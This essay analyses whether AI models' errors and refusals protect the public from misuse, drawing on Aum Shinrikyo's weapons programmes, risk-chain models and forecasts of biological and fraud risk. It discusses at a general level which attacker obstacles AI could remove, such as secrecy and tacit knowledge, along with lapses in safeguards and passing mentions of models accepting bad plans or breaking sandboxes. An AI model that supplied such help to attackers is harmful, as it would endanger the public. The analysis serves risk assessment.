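Developers have some of the missing data and could report how many accounts stop asking about a dangerous subject after a refusal, how many persist and how many disappear. The accounts that disappear are hard to interpret because a company can't tell whether the user lost interest or moved to a competitor. Companies already share findings about users they ban, and they would need a similar arrangement to count how many users turn up at another company after a refusal, which would raise obvious privacy problems.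 Even that count would miss people who switched to a model on their own computer.

An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could pay volunteers to complete harmless biology tasks that a filter is known to block by mistake, and let them use any other model. They would record how many volunteers gave up, how long the others took to find an alternative, and how much worse their work was than that of a group with no filter. This would measure $w$, the delay and $u$ in one study. It would provide little evidence about exposure, and paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone with a grievance, so the measured $w$ would probably be too low for serious attackers.

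Anthropic's August update allows an easier comparison. If many biologists left Fable 5 for other companies' models in June and July and returned once Anthropic relaxed the filter, then switching is common even among people with no harmful intent. Determined attackers would presumably switch at least as often, so the protection refusals provide against them would depend mostly on how much worse the other models are.

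## Incompetent terrorists and criminals

Few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and many of the terrorists who tried failed because they lacked skill, misjudged their abilities or belonged to badly run groups. Most people with the training to do far more harm had no wish to. AI could weaken this accidental barrier by helping people who want to kill but lack the skill. How much it would help them depends on why earlier attempts failed, because AI that corrects technical mistakes would be of little use to a group that fails through haste or vanity.

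### Bungled attacks

"The Case for Calling Them Nitwits", a 2010 article by the terrorism scholars Daniel Byman and Christine Fair, describes terrorists who bungle simple schemes and blow each other up by mistake (extract in Harper's, *America's Challenge*, 2010). Paul Waldman, discussing the same article, gives the example of suicide bombers who set off their explosive vests by hugging each other goodbye. One such hug in the Afghan province of Paktika may have killed as many as six. The bombers presumably knew that the vests could explode, so better information probably would not have saved them.

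The political scientist Michael Kenney studied Islamist militants in Britain and Spain for *"Dumb" Yet Deadly* (2010). He attributed their poor tradecraft (skill at secret work) largely to a lack of practical experience, for which manuals and websites are a weak substitute. Militants with poor tradecraft can still be deadly. The Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005 killed more than 240 people between them.

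People enjoy retelling stories about clumsy bombers, so the stories can't show how common clumsiness is. They also involve fairly simple weapons. Biological and chemical weapons are much harder to make, and only a few groups have seriously tried.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its senior members included a physicist, a doctor, a chemist and a virologist. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws mainly on interviews with and letters from former members, some of them on death row.

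The cult's biological programme began in 1990 and never harmed anyone, as far as investigators can tell. Danzig and colleagues estimate from members' recollections that the cult made about 450 tonnes of a liquid meant to contain a deadly toxin. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but didn't fall ill. The cult sprayed the liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament without the authorities noticing. Later attacks with a second biological agent also failed.

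Danzig and colleagues list five possible reasons for the first failure, ranging from the starting material to the way the cult spread the product, but can't tell which applied. Bleek calls the programme's failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had cleared the obstacle that stopped it, several others would probably have stopped it instead.

The chemical programme made the sarin, a nerve agent, that members released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people by Danzig and colleagues' count and sending about 6,000 for treatment. The attack could have been much worse. Some months earlier, the cult had thrown away purer sarin because it feared discovery, and it then attacked before it was ready because it expected a police raid. Its sarin factory never reached production. The cult's doctor, who worked on the weapons and knew the programme well, later offered the opinion that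 it would have done so within a few years.

Danzig and colleagues don't find the cult's many failures comforting. Aum repeatedly had accidents, changed course and abandoned its programmes, yet it kept returning to them and eventually made a weapon that worked. They conclude that terrorists need time for trial and error, and that a group that looks ridiculous may only be at an early stage. Bleek adds that Aum's problems came as much from its own bungling as from the difficulty of the task, so a later group might do better.

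### What an AI adviser could have fixed

Aum's failures had at least five kinds of cause, and a capable AI adviser would have helped with some much more than others.

| Cause | What happened in Aum | What an AI adviser could add |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | The head of the biological programme had trained on viruses but had to work with bacteria | Many of the missing facts |
| Tacit knowledge | He had little practical experience of such work | Some help in finding faults, less with handling |
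| Management | Religious rank and fundraising helped decide who had authority | Sound advice, if the leaders listened |
| Secrecy | The cult couldn't recruit openly or easily get a second opinion | Expertise without an outsider |
| Haste | Leaders set excessive targets and attacked early | Faster work, but not patience |

The first two causes are hard to separate. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." Researchers who run laboratory trials disagree about how quickly a novice can acquire that feel. An adviser that recognised and explained a failed step would at least have shortened the trial and error.

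Secrecy may be the cause of incompetence that AI changes most. Danzig and colleagues explain that relying on a small trusted circle keeps a programme hidden but limits the skills available to it, a dilemma that other groups are likely to share. A company that needs a bacteriologist can advertise for one, whereas Aum gave the job to whichever loyal member's skills seemed closest. They suggest as a rule of thumb that a bomb maker needs days to make a weapon, a chemist weeks and a biologist months. The longer projects need more expertise and more secrecy. An AI model could supply some of that expertise without anyone else joining the conspiracy.

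Secrecy also kept Aum from learning why it had failed. The head of the biological programme blamed the spraying equipment, while others blamed the product. According to CNAS, leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. An AI adviser with no position to protect might have given a more honest opinion, though it would have relied on what these same people told it. It might also have accepted their bad ideas, as Claude Mythos Preview sometimes did in Anthropic's planning trial.

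The leaders would then have had to act on the advice, and Aum had a poor record of doing so. Bleek reports that the cult sprayed its toxin even though it had no effect on mice. According to Danzig and colleagues, a few of the mice did die, which left the doctor who ran the tests some room for doubt. In both accounts the cult went ahead despite a warning, so it might also have ignored a more accurate AI.

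A faster project would also spend less time exposed to the police. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret programme has a 3% chance each month of being brought to an end. It would have a 48% chance of surviving for two years and a 69% chance of surviving for one. AI could therefore help a hasty group by shortening its project, even if the group became no more patient.

Much larger organisations have had similar problems. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, as summarised in a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, describes how the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, as well as Aum's, spent heavily and achieved little of military value. Besides tacit knowledge, she stresses the need to integrate the phases of a project and the damage secrecy does when managers have to take their subordinates' results on trust. The reviewer found her account persuasive but had not checked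 its facts.

Governments could hire far more experts than any cult could, so their disappointing results suggest that a lack of factual knowledge was rarely the main obstacle. But the comparison is imperfect, because armies want weapons they can store, aim and rely on, while a terrorist might settle for much less.

### Ability without motive

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the ability and the motive to cause mass harm may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably disciplined and has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to kill at random. A disturbed loner may want to but lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the abilities of a trained virologist. He imagines a model guiding an average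 person through weeks or months of work and helping whenever something goes wrong, much as technical support does.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Among billions of people, at least a few would use such a weapon even if doing so greatly harmed them. On his account, civilisation has survived partly by luck, because the most destructive technologies have so far been hard to use.

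The correlation between skill and motive affects how safe the world was before AI, but the danger afterwards depends almost entirely on how many people have the motive and can make use of the AI. Suppose that, among a billion adults, one in a million wants to cause mass death and one in 10,000 could do it. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If skilled people are only a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, the number is 0.01. Now suppose that AI gives the ability to one in ten of the 1,000 people with the motive. In either case, about 100 people then have both.

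The correlation may also be weaker than Amodei's description of the virologist suggests. He concedes, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that many terrorists seem at least relatively well educated. Aum easily attracted science graduates. Education in general may not protect the public much, but the particular experience needed for a biological weapon is so rare that few people with a motive have it.

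Some attackers have had both the motive and the ability. Amodei's examples are Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who carried out bombings for nearly 20 years before the FBI caught him, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters but died before he could stand trial. A competent loner has no accomplices who might talk or blunder, and has less need of an AI. Kaczynski's patience and caution helped him as much as any technical knowledge, and an unskilled person doesn't become patient or cautious by consulting a chatbot.

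### Many weak attackers and a few strong ones

If AI mainly helps unskilled attackers, the danger depends on how many there are and how far they are from succeeding without it. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of independent steps. It assumes that most actors have little power and a few have a great deal, and that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

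The model in *Who Should We Fear More* implies that a powerful actor would be the most likely culprit if an attack occurred, even though weak actors are far more numerous, because weak actors almost always fail when an attack requires many steps. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

A simpler version with two groups and invented numbers shows why. Let $N_w$ weak actors each pass a step with probability $p_w$, and $N_s$ strong actors with probability $p_s$. If everyone makes one attempt at a chain of $n$ steps, the expected number of successes is

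$$E = N_w\,p_w^{\,n} + N_s\,p_s^{\,n}$$

In a ten-step attempt, a weak actor who passes each step about 32% of the time succeeds about once in 100,000 tries, while a strong actor who passes each step about 63% of the time succeeds about once in 100. If each actor tries once, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for a group of 10,000 weak actors and 0.5 for a group of 50 strong ones.

Suppose that AI makes weak actors ten times as likely to succeed and doesn't help strong ones. The weak group's expected successes rise from 0.1 to 1, and its share of all expected successes rises from a sixth to two-thirds. The chance of at least one successful attack rises from about 45% to 78%. Raising the weak actors' chance of success from 32% to 40% at each of the ten steps is enough to produce this tenfold increase. Each weak actor would still have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so a laboratory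 trial with a few hundred novices would almost certainly record no successes before or after the change.

AI could also remove steps altogether, for instance by doing work that a person used to do. That would help both groups:

| Steps left | Expected successes, weak group | Expected successes, strong group | Weak group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 44% |
| 7 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 61% |

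The weak group's faster growth carries over to real cases, but the totals don't, because they come from invented numbers. Each step holds back weak actors more than strong ones, so weak actors gain more when a step is removed.

The steps in a real project differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step limits an actor most. If a weak actor could obtain the necessary materials unnoticed only once in 1,000 tries, perfect advice about everything else could not raise the overall chance of success above one in 1,000. The tenfold gain in the example assumes that AI helps with the hardest step.

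### Would unskilled people attempt it?

The example also assumes that all 10,000 weak actors attempt the same difficult attack. Most violent people use simpler weapons, such as guns, knives, cars or homemade bombs. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, recommended biological weapons in his manifesto but used a bomb and guns himself. Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that Breivik obtained any biological weapons.

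If only one in 100 of the weak actors tried the ten-step attack, AI's help would raise their expected successes from 0.001 to 0.01, while the strong group's would stay at 0.5. This tenfold improvement would hardly matter, because making the 50 strong actors even slightly more effective would add more danger than helping the 10,000 weak ones did.

Amodei calls a version of this the best objection to his view. Biological weapons may put off many violent people because they can infect the attacker, don't suit fantasies of armed combat and are hard to aim at particular victims. An attack may also take months of careful work, which demands more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei replies that this is flimsy protection, because motives change, ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers can be very patient, and one success is enough even if the motive is rare. He would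 bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the combined risk from millions of people over several years.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mostly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people and groups would use it if it became widely available. The historical record only partly supports this. If many people had the motive and lacked only the skill, one might expect many failed attempts, but Bleek counts just two known non-government attempts to make and spread biological weapons through the air, Aum's and the 2001 letters. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, described Aum as the only group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents.

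People may also not attempt an attack because they expect to fail. After his followers' repeated failures, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their effort. He was wrong, but his reasoning shows that would-be attackers care about their chances. If AI made success look more likely, more people might try, so AI could increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate. A chatbot that overstated its abilities could encourage attempts even if its advice were bad.

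*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. That period ended long ago without an attack on the scale they feared. They seem to have overestimated terrorists' interest, skill or both. Their forecasts predate AI advisers, so they don't refute Amodei, but they are a reason for caution because they show how easily experts move from believing an attack is possible to predicting one soon.

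Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model, argue that AI companies' focus on one unskilled actor, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. Mauroni quotes them with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Their argument fits the risk-chain model, in which strong actors are more likely to be responsible for an attack as long as the chain has many steps.

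### Police and suppliers

Other people can still stop a plot when the plotters have good advice. Danzig and colleagues find that the Japanese police were remarkably slow to investigate Aum, but that even their occasional attention did a lot of damage to the weapons programmes. In 1990, the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. An AI could have told Aum how to rebuild the facilities, but it couldn't have told the cult whether the police were about to raid them.

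AI may make informants and undercover officers less useful, because a plotter who asks a private model for help doesn't risk asking one of them. Unskilled plotters have run this risk most often because they have needed the most help, so they would benefit most from avoiding it. They would still have to buy and store materials and keep quiet about the plot, and a mistake in any of these could give them away.

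Suppliers protect the public only if they check their customers. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order filled an order that included a sequence from a dangerous virus. When he wrote, American law didn't require them to screen such orders. Someone with the sequence would still have much more to do to make a weapon, but the result suggests that some of the obstacles outside AI are weaker than they seem. Governments can strengthen supplier checks regardless of how often AI makes mistakes.

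### The plots nobody hears about

Incompetent plotters are more likely to get caught, which makes plotters in general look more incompetent than they are. Suppose that half of all plotters are clumsy and half careful, and that the police catch 80% of the clumsy ones and 20% of the careful ones. Four out of five captured plotters would be clumsy, and a historian who studied only those cases would wrongly conclude that most plotters are.

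This bias applies less to mass killings, because a careful plotter who succeeded in killing thousands would be hard to overlook. Most of the careful plotters who remain unseen must have given up, chosen smaller attacks or not yet finished preparing.

Some failures also go unrecorded, which biases the record the other way. Nobody outside Aum noticed its biological attacks in 1990, and investigators learned about them largely because the cult later used sarin on the subway. If it had disbanded in 1994, its biological programme might have remained unknown. Other groups may also have failed without being noticed. If so, incompetence has prevented more attacks than the record shows, and AI could remove more protection than the record suggests.

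### Plots in which attackers consulted chatbots

Amodei writes that attackers have already used language models, though not for biological attacks. On 1 January 2025, an American special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the vehicle exploded, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only public information, along with warnings. The soldier had years of military training, so ChatGPT's answers probably made little difference.

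In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and prosecutors accused a second man of sending him chemicals. The chatbot's explanations may have helped the bomber, but they would have been easier to replace than the supplier, since he could have found instructions elsewhere.

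Both men used explosives, as many attackers did before chatbots existed. The two cases show that people planning violence ask AI models questions, but not that AI turned a harmless person into a killer or led anyone to move from a simple weapon to a more destructive one.

Foiled plots are harder to assess. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor accused of preparing the poison ricin for a terrorist attack. His medical training set him apart from the unskilled loner in Amodei's argument. Because he was arrested before any attack, nobody can tell whether the alleged plan would have worked, with or without a chatbot's advice.

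To find out whether a model's advice mattered, investigators would have to compare what the suspect knew before asking, what the model answered, and what the suspect then did differently. The press usually gets only a list of the suspect's questions, which covers none of these. Complete chat logs could show what the model answered, and sometimes what the suspect did differently, if the suspect switched methods right after an answer. They could also reveal people who received correct instructions and still got them wrong, which would be the most direct evidence that a plotter's incompetence can remain a barrier even when the AI makes no mistakes.

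## How fast the protection is disappearing

An AI's errors stop protecting the public from a given kind of misuse only after three things have happened. Some model has to become accurate enough for the job, people with harmful aims have to be able to get a version without effective safeguards, and they have to learn to use it. If $T_a$ is the date when a model first becomes accurate enough, $L$ is the delay before an unguarded version is available, and $D$ is the further time attackers need to learn, the protection ends at

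$$T = T_a + L + D$$

Two people who disagree about when AI becomes dangerous may simply be forecasting different parts of this sum.

The delay $L$ depends mostly on open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by several months, but a company's own releases can shorten it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI put hacking abilities on general sale two weeks after restricting comparable ones to vetted security teams. Only the safeguards on the new model, GPT-6.2, now keep the public from using those abilities. OpenAI calls them its strongest yet, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so PYMNTS probably goes too far in concluding that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders.

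Safeguards can also lapse by accident. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an unplanned gap in filtering that lasted 11 months and affected contractors rather than the public. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model with its separate filters switched off rarely refused requests on one test of misuse. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

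Attackers can shorten $D$ by practising on weaker models. The criminals in Anthropic's September 2026 report already had systems for running AI agents, so they could try a better model as soon as they got one. Someone starting a first laboratory project has much more to learn.

### Steady gains and sudden changes

Suppose that developers halve an AI's per-step error rate every year, that every step of a plan has to go right, and that nobody corrects the errors.

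| Year | Errors per step | 1 step succeeds | 20 steps succeed | 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 1% | Practically never |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 98% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 99% | 78% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 99% | 88% | 53% |

The AI improves at the same rate throughout, but the 100-step plan has almost no chance of success for the first two years, and within another three it is more likely to succeed than fail. If 77 people tried it each year, about as many as used AI in the Active Site laboratory trial, probably at most one would succeed in year 2, about 6 in year 3 and about 22 in year 4. A run of failures is therefore only weak evidence that attempts will fail the following year.

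In Anthropic's trial of virology protocols, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, which may be on the flat part of such a curve. If all 18 were equally likely and independent, a protocol would have a 0.7% chance of containing none. At an average of 1.8, the level Anthropic had said it would consider notable, the chance would be 15%, and at 0.7 it would be about half. Removing the next few failures could therefore raise the chance far more than the improvement so far has.

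The jump happens only if the AI's accuracy is what limits the plan, so whether there will be a sudden change in biology depends on how much of the difficulty is in the hands-on work.

### Forecasters were too slow on tests and too fast in the laboratory

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts also said how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

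| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. But the experts were estimating the risk if leading models had to be proprietary and hard to trick, and if major economies required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. Capable open-weight models are already free to download, so the 0.4% applies to safer conditions than today's.

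Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. AI had probably also gained another of the listed abilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

The early result would justify the experts raising their estimate of the risk fivefold only if a high score on the test meant, as they assumed, that AI could give people substantial practical help. The Active Site trial tested this assumption with novices, some of whom used o3 itself, and found no clear benefit.

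The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people before that trial's results came out and reached 65 of them again afterwards. This time they had overestimated AI. The 17 virologists were furthest off. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 16% among the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small, but knowing the laboratory work evidently didn't help the virologists predict how novices would do.

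After learning the result, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those of 2025, because this survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage and included accidental releases. The initial forecasts also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

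The same people predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both figures may be too low, because they were predicted before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the cloning failures to wrong choices that newer models could have prevented. A repeat of the same size would be unlikely to distinguish the two rates. Among 77 people, 7% is about five successes and 11% is eight or nine, a difference that chance could easily produce.

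*AI and Biological Risk*, one forecaster's timeline, predicted that AI would first be able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons in late 2025. The results of the Active Site trial suggest that was too early, but it was about when AI companies became unwilling to rule out that their models could give such help.

### What developers concluded about their own models

In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o below medium risk in biology. In July 2025, it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of such help and was acting as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

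The companies have since become less tentative. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reaches its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. In October, the company's filing for a stock-market listing stated that its best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people develop such weapons, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A company has legal reasons to describe risks fully to investors, so the wording may reflect lawyers' caution as well as new evidence.

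In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical" in hacking, the highest level in its framework. Its specialised hacking model moved from High to Critical between versions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6.2, released in November, is Critical in hacking but still High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological ability, and thezvi reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and slightly better on the Critical ones.

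A company that places a model above a threshold has decided to treat it as dangerous based on what it could do without safeguards, rather than on observed attacks. In terms of the three dates, the decision is therefore a cautious estimate of $T_a$. An attack could still be years away, or might never come if nobody with the motive gets access. Thresholds also change. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) slightly revised the company's threshold for novel weapons.

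Refusals make a model's underlying ability hard to measure. On the OpenAI biology test, for example, GPT-6 Astra's score could be anywhere between 63% and 90%. GPT-Rosalind-6, a later model that OpenAI supplies only to approved organisations, has the same parameters as Astra but refuses less, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It declined 9.4% of the questions, compared with Astra's 29.2%, and scored 78.3%, or 85.0% if every refusal counts as correct. Both models' real ability on this test is therefore probably close to the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI adds that such tests don't fully examine a model's ability to cause biological harm.

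In Anthropic's newest results, the help the model gives is growing faster than the quality of the finished work. Teams had 16 hours to work on difficult technical scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. The blogger thezvi, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would reach it. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how close the next model is to the threshold.

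### Reasons to expect slower erosion

Reliability has improved less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that models from all the leading developers had similar reliability, so the lag looks like a problem with the technology rather than one company's neglect. The lag may not last, because customers want it fixed. The same paper cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

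Laboratory work is still hard, and criminals don't take up every new tool immediately. About six years after the GPT-3 researchers looked for misuse, Google described it as industrial in scale.

Defenders use the new models too. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, rated high-severity, and The Indian Express reports that Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler flaws to find, but also that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. Firefox clearly still has flaws, and few organisations have Mozilla's staff or its early access to models.

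In biology, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Homeland Security Newswire's digest *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* says biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise". Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* warns that DNA screening isn't on track to work well enough before high-risk models are widely available. If so, the new defences may not be ready until after the accidental barriers have gone.

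### A forecast for online fraud

AI that is accurate enough for much of online fraud is already available, as Czybik and colleagues' phishing test showed. Forecasts are still needed of how far criminals will take the technology and how much more they will steal.

Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In mid-2026, the experts surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median forecast of $35 billion for 2028 if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion.

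If losses kept doubling about every three years, they would reach about $43 billion in 2028 and $87 billion in 2031, which is more than the experts' median forecast for rapid progress. Record losses would therefore be poor evidence that better AI was the cause.

A rough forecast can keep the two causes apart. Let $g$ be the yearly growth factor without further improvement in AI, and $e$ the extra share of losses that better AI adds by 2028:

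$$\text{losses in 2028} = \$21\text{ billion} \times g^3 \times (1 + e)$$

| | Growth per year without better AI | Extra from better AI | Losses in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | None | $32 billion |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | $44 billion |
| High | 25% | 43% | $59 billion |

The growth rates are judgements, set below the recent average of 27% a year because AI may already account for some of that growth. The low case assumes that criminals can't move the stolen money any faster, even with better chatbots. The 43% in the high case is the gap between the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid progress. It probably overstates the effect of fewer errors, since rapid progress would also give criminals new abilities.

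The forecast will have been wrong if the total for 2028 is below $32 billion or above $59 billion. The total for 2026 will give an early indication, because steady growth towards either end of that range would put it between about $24 billion and $30 billion. Even if the 2028 total is inside the range, the forecast could be wrong about the cause. If records seized from scammers in 2028 show that they need as many working hours per victim as they did in 2025, better AI hasn't removed the limit it should have removed, and something else is driving the losses.

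### A forecast for biological weapons

The forecast is for when wrong written advice will stop being a main obstacle for an individual or small group of modest means. It starts from the average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the threshold for accurate enough advice is an average of 0.7.

The average for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out four or five months before Mythos Preview, was 5.6. Those two figures imply that the number of failures halves about once a year, but they come from only 22 people, and Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, so the table uses a range of 6 to 18 months. The delays are judgements. The shortest wait for an unguarded version matches the smallest estimates of the open-weight lag. The longest adds time for people who need a model small enough to run at home and for developers leaving dangerous biology out of the training data.

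| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for critical failures to halve | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Advice accurate enough ($T_a$) | August 2027 | December 2028 | April 2030 |
| Wait for a version without effective safeguards ($L$) | 4 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Time attackers need to learn ($D$) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Wrong advice no longer a main obstacle | June 2028 | September 2030 | October 2033 |

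The early column applies if everything goes fast and the late column if everything goes slowly, so a date near the middle is more likely than either. Novices might take longer than the table shows, because the people in Anthropic's trial had doctorates in biology and could catch some of the model's mistakes.

None of these is the date of an attack, because an attacker would still need materials, practical skill and luck. The best available guide to the risk of a major human-caused outbreak after that date is the Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimates for hypothetical repeats of the Active Site trial. The median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. A reasonable forecast is that the yearly risk rises from about 0.2% now to between 0.3% and 1.3%.

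Repeating the written and laboratory trials would be a much faster way to check this than waiting for an outbreak. If the chance of an outbreak is 0.7% a year, there is a 93% chance that ten years will pass without one.

- If biologists with the best models still average more than about two critical failures after October 2027, even the late column is too early.
- If they average fewer than 0.7 before August 2027, or if an open-weight model matches that result within four months of the best closed one, the early column is too late.
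- If novices in a new laboratory trial choose the right materials and methods but still succeed only about 5% of the time, the dates may be right but the predicted rise in risk is too large.

The forecast also assumes that a person must learn and do the work. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own, bought the materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. If AI agents began to buy materials and do laboratory work reliably for their users, $D$ could shrink from a year or two to weeks, and the user's clumsiness would no longer offer much protection.

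## Whether reliability research should count lost protection as a cost

Many people who remove AI's faults are trying to make it safer. A team that teaches an AI agent to notice its own mistakes may want to prevent errors in small firms' tax returns, but the same skill would help an extortionist's agent. Most arguments about whether the team should count that help against its project come from a broader debate over whether alignment research makes misuse easier.

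### Friederich's argument and the alignment tradeoff

Simon Friederich gave a simple argument for counting lost protection as a cost in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023). He wrote that a completely aligned AI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. If such an AI were also much more capable than people, the few who controlled it could have far more power than any present technology gives anyone. Its alignment would not stop them from using that power against everyone else.

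Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share this worry but deny that it follows from the definition alone, because it matters whose goals the AI serves. An AI aligned with a company's directors could ignore everyone else, whereas one aligned with everybody whose interests count would leave nobody to ignore. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might share its owner's goals today without following them as they change, which would make it hard to use in a long scheme. They conclude that the question is empirical and depends on the techniques developers actually use. Their answer rests on three premises:

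1. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes an AI more useful to people with harmful aims.
2. Training for harmlessness only partly offsets this.
3. Whoever controls a model can use the same techniques to give it harmful aims.

From these they infer that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

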